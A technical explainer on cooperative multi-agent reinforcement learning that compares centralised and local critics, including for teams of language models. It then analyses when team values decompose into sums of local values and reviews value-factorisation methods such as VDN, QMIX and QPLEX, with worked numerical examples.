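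Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. When both listen, the team loses 2 points, and each agent hears which side the tiger is on, with 85% accuracy. The team gains 20 points if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. The episode ends once a door opens.

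Suppose the agents listen twice and then each opens the door that seems safer, guessing if the two reports conflict. Each picks the safe door 85% of the time, so the doors are worth

$$0.7225 \times 20 - 0.0225 \times 50 - 0.255 \times 100 = -12.175$$

on average. Two rounds of listening cost another 4 points. The correct value at the start, with no discounting, is therefore −16.175.

The state critic's estimate is −18.175 instead. The state contains the tiger's position but no record of how often the agents have listened. The team listens on two of every three visits to a state, so the recursion gives each round of listening a two-thirds chance of being followed by another. This produces an average of three rounds of listening instead of two, which makes the estimate 2 points too low.

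The error is much larger once the agents have useful information. If each has heard the tiger on the left twice, they can be 99.9% sure where it is, and opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93. (Lyu and colleagues also give 19.93 as the value of listening once more before opening, but it should be 17.93 after subtracting the penalty for listening.) The state critic's value for listening is still −18.175, whatever the agents have heard, so it is a poor guide to whether gathering information is worthwhile.

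Lyu and colleagues prove that a state critic's biased values bias the update in some problems, though the errors can also cancel. When the update is biased, the usual guarantee of convergence to a local optimum no longer applies. COMA's original convergence argument reduced the problem to the single-agent case, which they say is valid only if the agents can observe the full state. If the state critic is unbiased, its updates are still at least as noisy as those of the joint-history critic.

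Adding the joint history to the state removes the bias. Once $\mathbf{h}$ is given, the agents' actions no longer depend on $s$, and the correct average holds:

$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$$

The history tells this critic how many times the agents have listened, and its value at the start of Dec-Tiger is −16.175 wherever the tiger is. The same two-stage averaging as before shows that its expected update equals that of the joint-history critic. The price is more noise, since the actor now has to average over hidden states as well:

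$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{g}_{\mathbf{h},s}] \ge \mathrm{Var}[\hat{g}_{\mathbf{h}}] \ge \mathrm{Var}[\hat{g}_i]$$

If accurate critics were free, then, the local critic would be the best choice for training decentralised actors.

### What happened in the experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested local-history and joint-history critics on common benchmarks, mostly with 20 runs per method. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, including small box-pushing tasks, a predator-and-prey task, a traffic-merging task and scenarios from the StarCraft benchmark. This agrees with the theorem about equal average updates, though similar learning curves could have other causes.

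Where results with the local and joint-history critics differed, the local critic usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, agents with local critics outperformed those with the joint-history critic, which stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. That avoids the penalty for opening different doors, but the agents can't reliably find the safe one. In Cleaner, two agents earn rewards for covering new ground in a maze with two paths, so they should split up. With the joint-history critic, both took the longer path. On navigation tasks where agents must avoid collisions, runs with local critics consistently settled on the best solution, but some runs with the joint-history critic did not.

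Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to noisier updates, but the evidence is at best suggestive. In one test, two agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment, and the joint-history critic fell behind when the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12. A larger grid makes the teammate's observations more varied, which should add noise, but it also gives the critic a harder function to learn. The test doesn't separate the two effects.

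The central critic didn't solve cooperation problems in longer tasks either. In Move Box, two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a nearby target for 10 points or to a distant one for 100. Teams trained with either history-based critic settled for the nearby target. Teams trained with the state critic reached the distant one. The state critic's bias seems to have pushed them away from the safe solution by luck, since the theory gives no reason to expect this in general. In a recycling task where large items need two robots and each robot observes only its own battery, no team learned to collect large items, whichever critic it was trained with.

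With COMA, the state critic gave the best results in most of the StarCraft scenarios tested. Lyu and colleagues explain that units see everything within a certain radius and distant units seldom affect what they should do, so the agents have little need to remember or gather information. This makes the state a compact summary with little bias. In the predator-and-prey task, the critic with both history and state outperformed the critics with only one, especially late in training. On most other tasks, all three performed similarly. Lyu and colleagues recommend the combined critic as the default for an unfamiliar task, even though its updates should be the noisiest.

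### The case for an easier critic

That recommendation makes sense only because real critics are never fully accurate. The theorems compare critics that have already converged, but in practice the critic learns alongside the actors, and its errors bias their updates.

A central critic often has an easier learning problem than a local one. In the Climb Game, its estimate of 11 for the best pair of actions remains correct however agent 2's policy changes. The local value of $u_1$ is −6.3 if agent 2 plays randomly, 0 if it always plays $u_3$ and 11 if it always plays $u_1$, so a local critic has to relearn the value when agent 2's policy changes. In longer tasks the central critic's target changes too, but the critic doesn't have to infer from rewards alone what the teammates have just seen and done. The state is also usually a shorter and simpler input than a history.

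Lyu and colleagues describe the choice of critic as a trade-off between bias in the critic and variance in the actor's updates. A local critic gives the least noisy updates in theory, but its values are the hardest to learn. The reverse is true of a critic that uses both history and state. Larger teams make both problems worse, because a central critic's input grows with every agent and a local critic has to average over more teammates. Lyu and colleagues recommend starting with local critics when no simulator is available for joint training, and cite independent PPO's strong results as a sign that local critics can be accurate enough.

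The variance theorem is also limited to updates in which the critic's value replaces the return. Many methods instead subtract the critic's estimate from the observed reward as a baseline, and a central critic can then reduce noise. Suppose robot A's bin is full and A either empties it or does nothing, with equal probability, while B always tends its own bin. If A empties its bin, the team earns 4 when B's bin was full and 2 when it was empty. If A does nothing, the team earns 2 or 0. A baseline that uses only A's bin is 2, so emptying the bin scores 2 or 0. A baseline that also includes B's bin is 3 when that bin is full and 1 when it is empty, so emptying always scores 1. The average score is the same with both baselines, but the second removes the noise from B's bin.

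### Teams of language models

In the most direct recent test of the trade-off, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models that work in parallel and share a reward. In their CoLLM-CC method, a single critic, itself a language model, estimates the team value from both models' dialogue histories. In CoLLM-DC, each model has its own critic, which receives only that model's history. Both methods use the critic's estimate as a baseline for the observed reward, as in the example above. In longer tasks, they also use the critic to estimate the value of what comes next.

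The comparison also includes MAGRPO, which has no critic. It samples $K$ joint responses at each point and compares their returns. The cost rises steeply with the number of turns, because every sampled response needs $K$ continuations of its own. For $n$ agents and $H$ turns, a full episode takes

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

model calls. Two agents with $K = 4$ need 40 calls for two turns but 680 for four, so Liu and colleagues reduced $K$ to 2 on their four-turn tasks, which brings the number down to 60.

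There were five tasks. Two were single-turn writing tasks, in which the agents summarised Reddit posts in one and expanded abstracts into introductions in the other, and were scored on length balance, consistent style and transitions. In a two-turn coding task, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. The last two were four-turn Minecraft tasks, in which the agents built a word out of blocks in one and built a house while fighting off spiders in the other. Overlap measures how closely the building matched the plan. All results are averages over five runs.

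| Task | Turns | Measure | No critic (MAGRPO) | Local critics (CoLLM-DC) | Central critic (CoLLM-CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | Score, % | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 1 | Score, % | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding | 2 | Tests passed, % | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Word in blocks | 4 | Overlap, % | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| House | 4 | Overlap, % | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| House | 4 | Health left, % | 80.2 | 43.8 | 86.4 |

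The methods performed almost equally well on the writing tasks, partly because a central critic has almost no information that a local one lacks. Both agents' prompts contain the same post or abstract, and there is only one turn. Liu and colleagues found that local critics had trouble converging on the introduction-writing task, and attributed this to the critics' restricted information. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the shared prompts, and the cause may instead be the training of two separate critics.

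The difference was clearer on the coding tasks. One wrong token can break a program, so the reward is sparse and can drop abruptly. The central critic reached stable performance after about 2,000 training steps. MAGRPO needed about 5,000 to reach a similar level, and the local critics were still oscillating at around 4,500 steps. On the Minecraft tasks, the local critics failed to converge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the partner's changing policy, whose effects accumulate over four turns.

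The theorem about equal average updates assumes that both critics have converged, and these results show what can happen when one doesn't, so they don't contradict it. They are also weaker evidence about the separate effects of horizon and sparsity than the paper's conclusion suggests. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues classify writing as a short task with dense rewards, coding as a short task with sparse rewards, and Minecraft as a long task. No task appears in both a short and a long version, or with both dense and sparse rewards, and the models differ between tasks.

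The test sets are small too, with 16 coding problems and two buildings for each Minecraft task. The gap of about 16 points between central and local critics in coding is two to three problems, and the 0.9-point gap between the central critic and MAGRPO is little evidence of a difference. The central critic's 18-point lead over MAGRPO in building words is more substantial, but it was measured on only two words.

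The central critic also took less time and memory to train than the two local ones. On the coding task, it needed 11.1 hours on an H200 processor and 107 gigabytes of memory, compared with 13.4 hours and 126 gigabytes for the local critics. MAGRPO needed only 4.5 hours and 94 gigabytes, so a critic may not be worth the extra time and memory on tasks where MAGRPO performs as well. Chen and colleagues argue that in longer interactions, a critic like the one in CoLLM-CC has difficulty extracting the state of the task from the long joint history.

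## When the team value is a sum of local values

A central critic has to cover every combination of situations its agents can be in, and ten agents with 20 possible states each already have about $10^{13}$ combinations. A common shortcut is to learn one function per agent and add the results:

$$V(s_1, \dots, s_N) \approx V_1(s_1) + \dots + V_N(s_N)$$

When the team value is a sum of local values, ten agents need only 200 numbers. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, trace this idea back to index policies, a family of scheduling rules, and say that little theory has explained why it works so well.

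The best value function may lack a simple structure even when the description of the system has one. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) cites Koller and Parr (1999) for this point and therefore uses sums of simple functions as an approximation. Chen and Peng found the condition under which a sum of local values is exact.

### Local rewards and one transition matrix

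Take two agents, A and B. Each observes its own local state and chooses an action, and $z_A = (s_A, a_A)$ stands for A's state and action together. The team's reward is the sum of two local rewards, $r_A(z_A) + r_B(z_B)$. The transition matrix has a row for every joint situation $(z_A, z_B)$ and a column for every situation that could follow it:

$$P(z_A', z_B' \mid z_A, z_B) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\; \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')$$

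The second factor is the policy, so the same environment has a different matrix under a different policy. The policy can also be a central controller that observes both states before choosing the actions.

Since the rewards add up, so do their expectations. The team value is always the expected future reward of A plus the expected future reward of B:

$$Q(z_A, z_B) = \bar{Q}_A(z_A, z_B) + \bar{Q}_B(z_A, z_B)$$

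But each term can depend on both agents' situations. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same split and then replaces each term with a function of one agent's own history and action. Any error comes from that replacement, which is harmless for A's term if B's situation does not affect the rewards A will collect.

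### Separable and entangled systems

Chen and Peng call a system separable if its transition matrix is a linear combination of independent per-agent transitions:

$$P(z_A', z_B' \mid z_A, z_B) = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)}(z_A' \mid z_A)\, P_B^{(j)}(z_B' \mid z_B), \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

If no such combination exists, the system is entangled. The name comes from quantum physics, where two particles are entangled if their joint state is not a mixture of independent states.

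Two agents that never affect each other are separable, with a single term in the sum. But separable agents can also be closely coupled. In one of Chen and Peng's examples, a random draw at each step activates one of two agents and leaves the other idle. With equal chances, the matrix is

$$\tfrac12\, P_A^{\text{active}} P_B^{\text{idle}} + \tfrac12\, P_A^{\text{idle}} P_B^{\text{active}}.$$

Suppose each agent holds a bit, which it flips when active and keeps when idle. Anyone who sees A's bit change knows that B's did not. But A's bit flips half the time whatever B's bit is, so B's bit does not help predict A's.

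This suggests a simpler test. Summing the definition over everything B might do next removes B from the right side altogether, which leaves

$$P(z_A' \mid z_A, z_B) = \sum_j x_j\, P_A^{(j)}(z_A' \mid z_A).$$

In a separable system, the probabilities for A's next situation depend only on A's present one, and likewise for B. Physicists call this property non-signalling, because neither side can use the system to send the other a message. The converse also holds, so any non-signalling system is also separable. *Simulating all non-signalling correlations via classical or quantum theory with negative probabilities* (2013) describes a constructive proof that any non-signalling system is a weighted combination of independent ones.

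Some of the weights may have to be negative, whereas the quantum definition allows only positive weights. Suppose each agent's next bit is a fair coin toss on its own, but the two next bits agree unless both current bits are 1, in which case they differ. Although this system passes the test, no lottery over independent rules can produce it, because any fixed pair of rules, one for each agent, breaks this pattern for at least one of the four combinations of current bits.

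### Why separability is enough, and when it is necessary

Chen and Peng prove that if a system is separable, the team value is exactly the sum of the agents' local values. Write $\bar{P}_A$ for the matrix on the right of the last equation. A's expected reward is $\bar{P}_A r_A$ one step ahead and $\bar{P}_A^2 r_A$ two steps ahead, so the value of all its rewards is

$$Q_A = r_A + \gamma \bar{P}_A r_A + \gamma^2 \bar{P}_A^2 r_A + \dots = (I - \gamma \bar{P}_A)^{-1} r_A,$$

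where $I$ is the identity matrix. Nothing in this series involves B. A can also learn $Q_A$ by temporal-difference learning on its own states, actions and rewards, because $\bar{P}_A$ describes exactly what A experiences.

In the random activation example, let each agent's reward be its own bit and let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. A's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every later step, so the expected discounted sum of A's rewards is $a + 0.9 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = a + 4.5$. The team value is $(a + 4.5) + (b + 4.5)$. A can predict its own term exactly, but it can't predict the team value exactly without knowing $b$.

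The team value can be a sum of local values even without separability. This can happen by coincidence for a particular reward, and it always happens when every reward is zero. Separability becomes necessary if the sum must hold for every choice of local rewards, with each agent's term derived from that agent's own reward.

To see why, set B's reward to zero, so that only A's term is left. The usual recursion for values then says

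$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_A(z_A') \mid z_A, z_B\big] = Q_A(z_A) - r_A(z_A).$$

The right side doesn't depend on B, so the left side can't either. Every function of A's situation is $Q_A$ for some reward $r_A$. The expected value of every such function is therefore independent of B, and so are the probabilities for A's next situation. The same argument works for B, so the system is non-signalling and hence separable.

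### Two agents that swap bits

Suppose A and B hold one bit each. At every step they swap bits with probability 8/9, and otherwise both bits are redrawn at random. A's reward is its current bit, B's reward is always zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. This system is entangled because A's next bit is usually the one B holds now.

In the long run all four pairs of bits are equally common. A earns 0.5 per step on average, which makes the average value $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$. The true value of holding bits $(a, b)$ is then

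$$V(a, b) = a + 0.9\Big[\tfrac89 V(b, a) + \tfrac19 \times 5\Big] = a + 0.8\, V(b, a) + 0.5.$$

Substituting the same equation for $V(b, a)$ gives $0.36\, V(a, b) = 0.9 + a + 0.8b$, or

$$V(a, b) = 2.5 + 2.78a + 2.22b.$$

A's bit is worth more than the single point it earns now because it comes back to A every second step. Each return is worth $0.8^2 = 0.64$ times as much as the one before, so the bit is worth $1 + 0.64 + 0.64^2 + \dots = 2.78$ in total. B's bit follows the same course one step later, so it is worth 0.8 times as much.

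| A's bit | B's bit | True value | Best prediction from A's bit | Temporal-difference estimate from A's bit | Jointly trained sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 3.61 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.72 | 3.61 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.28 | 6.39 | 5.50 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.50 | 6.39 | 5.50 | 7.50 |

If A knows only its current bit, its best prediction is the average team value over B's possible bits. That average is 3.61 when A holds 0 and 6.39 when A holds 1, and the prediction is always off by 1.11. An agent that also remembered its previous bit could do better, since B is probably holding that bit.

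### Why local temporal-difference learning misses the average

An agent that learns from its current bit by temporal-difference learning doesn't reach even these averages. It settles on 4.5 and 5.5.

Over all of A's experience, the next bit is equally often 0 and 1, whichever bit A holds now, because it usually comes from B. The next estimate that the learner uses for its correction therefore averages 5, and the learner arrives at $a + 0.9 \times 5 = a + 4.5$. It treats a bit that A gives away as lost. These are the same values as in the random activation example, where A's next bit was in fact random.

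*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) explains the bias for a single agent that can't see the whole state. One-step temporal-difference learning computes correct values for a simplified world, called the effective model, in which the observation is the state and each transition has its average probability. Monte Carlo estimation averages the actual returns, so it gives the average of the true values instead.

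Their example is a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a colour at the start, walks down a corridor where every square looks the same, and has to turn up or down at the end according to the colour. In the effective model, turning up reaches the goal half the time. In the real maze, turning up always reaches the goal after one colour and never after the other.

A parameter $\lambda$ blends the two methods, with $\lambda = 0$ for one-step learning and $\lambda = 1$ for actual returns. In the bit-swapping example, the difference between the two values A learns is

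$$V_A(1) - V_A(0) = \frac{1}{1 - 0.64\lambda},$$

which rises from 1 to the correct 2.78. Looking two steps ahead before relying on an estimate also gives the right averages here, because A's bit has usually come back by then. In other systems the effect of a hidden variable may take much longer to return.

Allen and colleagues use the disagreement as a warning that the observations omit relevant information. They prove that estimates with different $\lambda$ agree if the observations determine everything relevant about the future. If the estimates disagree under even one policy, they disagree under almost all policies. A could run both methods on its own data, find an estimate of 4.5 where the average return is 3.61, and conclude that its bit omits something relevant, without seeing B's bit.

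Agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement. Allen and colleagues constructed a parity task in which the estimates agree under every policy even though the agent needs memory. A simpler example has two agents, A and B. A always receives B's bit, but B draws a new one at every step. A's bits then look like independent coin tosses, and the two methods give the same correct averages. The system is still entangled, and B knows A's next reward when A does not.

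Reducing the disagreement between two value estimates can also help training. Allen and colleagues tested this on agents with memory in four large single-agent tasks with hidden information, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man. Agents trained to reduce the disagreement learned faster and finished with better scores than agents with the same kind of memory and ordinary training.

### A sum that the agents train together

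The last column of the table is exact, even though the system is entangled and the column is a sum of local terms, $2.5 + 2.78a + 2.22b$, in which $a$ is A's bit and $b$ is B's. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because B's term doesn't come from B's own reward. B earns nothing, so a learner that used only B's data would correctly give every bit the value 0. The coefficient 2.22 is the value of the rewards that A will collect with the bit B is holding.

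A learner can find this sum if it trains both terms on the team's reward. Sunehag and colleagues use a neural network for each agent. They add the networks' outputs, compare the total with the team reward plus the discounted total from the next step, and pass the error back through the addition to both networks. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) analyses a simplified version of this training, in which each round fits a new sum to targets computed from the previous sum.

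With the two bits, the fitting is easy to follow. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the weights on A's bit and B's bit. Each round sets

$$\alpha \leftarrow 1 + 0.8\beta, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 0.8\alpha.$$

With both weights starting at zero, the first round gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The next round raises $\beta$ to 0.8, because a bit worth 1 to A is about to arrive from B. Then $\alpha$ rises to 1.64, and the weights converge to 2.78 and 2.22. The constant 2.5 can go to either agent or be divided between them, so the terms aren't unique even when their sum is.

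A may be unable to predict the team value even when it is a sum of local terms. When A's bit is 0, its best prediction is 3.61. If A's term equals that prediction, B's term is $-1.11$ or $+1.11$, and A cannot know which. Joint training teaches each agent a useful function of its own data, but someone still has to add the two results to learn the team value.

Even joint training can fit the team value exactly for all local rewards only if the expected next value of any sum of local functions is also a sum of local functions. Swapping the bits meets this condition because each bit moves as a whole from one agent to the other. If A's next bit is instead 1 when both current bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, A's rewards over two steps are worth $a + 0.9ab$. No function of $a$ plus a function of $b$ equals the product $ab$. When all four pairs of bits are equally common, the best-fitting sum is off by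 0.225 for every pair.

### How large the error can be

For entangled systems, Chen and Peng bound the error of adding up locally learned values:

$$\big|Q(z_A, z_B) - Q_A(z_A) - Q_B(z_B)\big| \le \frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

Here $Q$ is the true team value, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the local values that the agents learn from their own data. The symbols $r_A$ and $r_B$ now stand for the largest local rewards in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The entanglement $E$ is the distance from the transition matrix to the nearest separable one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two matrices give to the same event in any joint situation.

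The constants come from following one agent's error.

1. In the nearest separable system, A's next step depends only on A's present situation, and the true probabilities are within $E$ of those in every joint situation.
2. The model that A effectively learns is an average of the true probabilities, so it too is within $E$ of the separable system. It is therefore within $2E$ of the truth.
3. A's values lie between $-r_A/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_A/(1-\gamma)$. Getting the next step's probabilities wrong by $2E$ changes its expected value by at most $4E r_A/(1-\gamma)$.
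4. A makes this error at every step. Discounting and adding up the errors multiplies the total by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

The same steps for B supply the other half of the bound.

In the bit-swapping example, A's next bit is 1 with probability 1/18 if B holds 0 and 17/18 if B holds 1. The closest single prediction is one half, so $E = 8/18 = 4/9$. The bound is then

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac49 \times 1}{0.01} = 160.$$

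The true worst error is 2, and the bound is 80 times that. Every value lies between 0 and 10, so the bound gives no information here. Three factors, $20 \times 2 \times 2$, account for all of the slack. The bound allows for learned values that range over 20 points, but A's differ by only 1. It allows A's model to be off by $2E$, when the model is off by $E$. It also allows errors to build up over ten steps' worth of discounted time, but random redraws cut that to five.

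With rewards between 0 and 1 for both agents and the same discount factor, the bound is $720E$. The team value is at most 20, so the bound is informative only when $E$ is below about 0.028. A large bound is not evidence that adding local values will fail. The bound also does not apply to a jointly trained sum, which fits this example perfectly.

### Many agents under an index policy

Index policies are a case where entanglement is small. They come from restless bandit problems, in which many agents keep changing state whether or not they are activated, and only a fixed number can be activated at each step. The policy assigns each local state a priority number, called an index, and activates the agents whose states have the highest indices. The agents are coupled because they compete to be activated.

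Chen and Peng prove that, under some technical conditions, the error of the summed local values grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ agents. The team value normally grows in proportion to $N$, so the error per agent shrinks. With 100 times as many agents, the total error can be ten times as large, while the team value is normally 100 times as large.

The reason is that the share of agents in each state is predictable when there are many agents. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and enough repair crews for 30. On average 20 machines are urgent, 25 are worn and 55 are fine, so the crews attend to every urgent machine and 10 of the worn ones, which gives a worn machine a 40% chance of repair. If the number of urgent machines varies as it would for independent machines, it typically ranges from 16 to 24, and the true chance ranges from 56% down to 24%. With 10,000 machines and 3,000 crews,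 the number of urgent machines typically ranges from 1,960 to 2,040, and the chance stays between about 42% and 38%, so a machine's own state is almost enough to predict its chance of repair.

The error in each agent's transition probabilities therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the sum of $N$ such errors grows like $\sqrt{N}$. This scaling holds only for situations that the policy usually produces. If all 10,000 machines became urgent at once, 7,000 would not get the repair assumed in their local values, and the error would be proportional to $N$. The argument also requires the mix of states to settle down. If the whole factory swung between good and bad periods, a machine's own state would not reveal which period the factory was in, however many machines there were.

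### Estimating entanglement from data

Chen and Peng also show that practitioners can estimate entanglement efficiently, and so check whether adding local values is likely to work before relying on it. This is feasible because the derivation of the bound uses only each agent's own next step and doesn't require estimating the full joint transition matrix, which has an enormous number of entries.

For the two bits, the calculation uses a log of joint experience to count how often A's next bit is 1 after each of the four pairs. These frequencies approach 1/18 or 17/18, depending on B's bit, and their distance from the best prediction based on A's bit alone approaches 4/9. The calculation is even simpler under an index policy, because each machine's wear and repair depend only on its own state and whether a crew came, so the machines are coupled only through the policy. One can sample joint states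 from a simulator and compare each machine's chance of a repair with the average for machines in the same condition.

Small samples can make agents look entangled when they are not. If A's next bit is a fair coin toss in every situation and the log contains ten visits to each, the observed frequencies will differ from one half by about 0.12 on average, just by chance. The estimate also needs data from both agents, so it is a check for designers to make during training or in simulation, whereas an agent can make the comparison by Allen and colleagues alone.

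### Where the theorems stop

All these results assume that each agent fully observes its local state. If each agent were in its own T-shaped maze, local learning from the current square alone would fail for every agent, even though the agents never interact.

The rewards must also be sums of local rewards, and the rubbish-clearing robots' reward fails this condition even in their one-step problem. When both small bins are full, the team earns 4 points if both robots stay, 6 if both go to the hall, and 2 if only one goes. If the reward were a term for A plus a term for B, the two outcomes where the robots act alike would have the same total as the two where they differ, but the totals are 10 and 4. The best sum is off by 1.5 points for all four outcomes, because the robots earn points from the large bin for being in the hall together.

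Finally, the policy is fixed, and a system that is separable under one policy can be entangled under another. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) and their successor QMIX also use the local functions to choose actions, so the policy changes as they learn.

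## Choosing actions from local values

Agents can choose the best actions even when their local values add up to the wrong team value, because each agent only has to rank its own best action first. For the rubbish-clearing robots with both small bins full, the best-fitting sum is off by 1.5 points for every outcome. But each robot's local term is one point higher for the hall than for its room, so both go to the hall, which is their best choice.

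### The individual-global-max condition

Methods that choose actions this way train one function $q_i(h_i, a_i)$ per agent and combine the outputs into an estimate $Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ of the team value. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the local functions utilities because they only rank an agent's actions.

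The individual-global-max condition, or IGM, which Son and colleagues named in 2019, requires that the agents' separate best actions make up the best joint action:

$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1} q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

Choosing actions from local utilities lets agents act alone. It also reduces the computation needed for training, because Q-learning has to find the best next joint action at every update. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions but only 100 local utilities to compare.

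The condition compares the utilities with $Q_{\text{tot}}$, which may be wrong about the best joint action. The condition is easy to satisfy in a single situation. If a reward table has one best outcome, we can give each agent a utility of 0 for its part in that outcome and −1 for every other action. The difficulties come from how a method builds $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and from each agent having to use the same utilities in situations it cannot tell apart.

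### Sums and monotonic mixing

VDN adds up the utilities and trains them together by minimising the squared temporal-difference error

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}^{-}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') - Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\Big)^2$$

over recorded steps. Here $\mathbf{h}'$ is the next joint history, and $Q_{\text{tot}}^{-}$ is an older copy of the networks that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so that the target stays steady. The algorithm finds the maximum by maximising each utility separately. After training, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, each agent keeps its own recurrent network. It feeds in its observations and takes the action with the highest output.

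Sunehag and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call the lazy agent problem. A central learner controlling two agents sometimes trained one to do useful work and the other to do nothing, because the second agent's exploration interfered with the first.

A sum can represent a reward table only if switching one agent's action changes the reward by the same amount whatever the others do. When robot A moves from its room to the hall, the team loses 2 points if B stays in its room and gains 4 if B is in the hall, so no sum can represent this table.

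QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network $f_s$ that never decreases when a utility increases:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(q_1, \dots, q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial q_i} \ge 0$$

The subscript $s$ is the state. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, takes in the state and produces the mixing network's weights, and QMIX takes their absolute values to make them non-negative. *QMIX* (2018) explains that if the state went directly into the mixing network along with the utilities, the non-negative weights would needlessly restrict how the team value could depend on the state.

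IGM follows because, if every agent takes the action with its highest utility, changing any of these actions cannot raise a utility and so cannot raise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses this argument for teams of language models, so that each model can choose alone at deployment. The loss is the same as for VDN, except that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ also depends on the state. Execution uses only the agents' own networks, without the mixing network, the hypernetwork or the state.

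In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) found that QMIX beat VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning on the StarCraft benchmark, especially on the harder tasks and those with several unit types.

With QMIX, the size of the gain from switching an action can depend on what the others do, but a gain cannot become a loss. QMIX can represent a task that gives 1 point if both agents act and nothing otherwise, which a sum cannot. It still cannot represent the robots' table, because A's move to the hall helps in one case and hurts in the other. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the best fits are as follows.

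| Robot A | Robot B | True reward | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | Room | 4 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| Room | Hall | 2 | 3.5 | 2.67 |
| Hall | Room | 2 | 3.5 | 2.67 |
| Hall | Hall | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

In the last column, the hall has the higher utility for both robots, so the estimate cannot fall when one robot leaves its room, although the true reward drops from 4 to 2. The best compromise gives each of the first three rows their average reward. Both methods get some values wrong here but still choose the correct actions.

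In other games the wrong values lead to wrong choices. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained two agents with three actions each. The team earned 12 if both picked action A, lost 12 if only one did, and otherwise got 0. QMIX estimated the value of both picking A as −12, and its agents avoided A.

As in the Climb Game, the partner's behaviour can hide the value of the good action. Against a partner that picks A with probability $p$, picking A earns $24p - 12$ on average and either other action earns $-12p$, so A is better only if $p$ is above one third. A random partner picks A a third of the time, so a small early drift away from A is enough to make both agents avoid it.

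### What QTRAN and QPLEX add

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced with the IGM condition, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a VDN-style sum. The sum must equal the joint value for the joint action the agents would choose and be at least as high for every other joint action. For the robots, utilities of 3 for the hall and 2 for the room give totals of 6, 5 and 4. These match the true reward of 6 for meeting in the hall and are never below the true reward for the other outcomes. The agents therefore choose correctly, and the unrestricted function holds the exact values. Enforcing these conditions exactly for every joint action takes too much computation, so QTRAN adds penalties for violating them. Rashid and colleagues report that the resulting method is hard to optimise and works poorly on StarCraft.

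QPLEX instead works with advantages, $u_i = q_i(h_i, a_i) - \max_{a} q_i(h_i, a)$, which are zero for an agent's favourite action and negative for the rest. It multiplies them by positive weights that can depend on everyone's histories and actions. Baisero and colleagues show that one such weight is enough to represent every value function that satisfies IGM, apart from some mathematically degenerate ones:

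$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = b(\mathbf{h}) + w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i u_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad w > 0$$

This fits the robots' table exactly if $b = 6$ and each robot has an advantage of −1 for staying in its room. When one robot stays, $w = 4$ and the value is $6 - 4 = 2$; when both stay, $w = 1$ and the value is $6 - 2 = 4$.

Baisero and colleagues add this layer to VDN or QMIX and call the result QFIX. In nine StarCraft scenarios, with five runs each, QFIX improved on both methods and was more stable than QPLEX. In the largest of these scenarios, the version based on VDN used a mixer with 138,000 parameters, compared with 882,000 for QPLEX. Enlarging QMIX's own mixer did not improve its results, so size alone does not explain the gain. Among the older methods, QPLEX came ahead of VDN and QMIX on average return but behind both on win rate.

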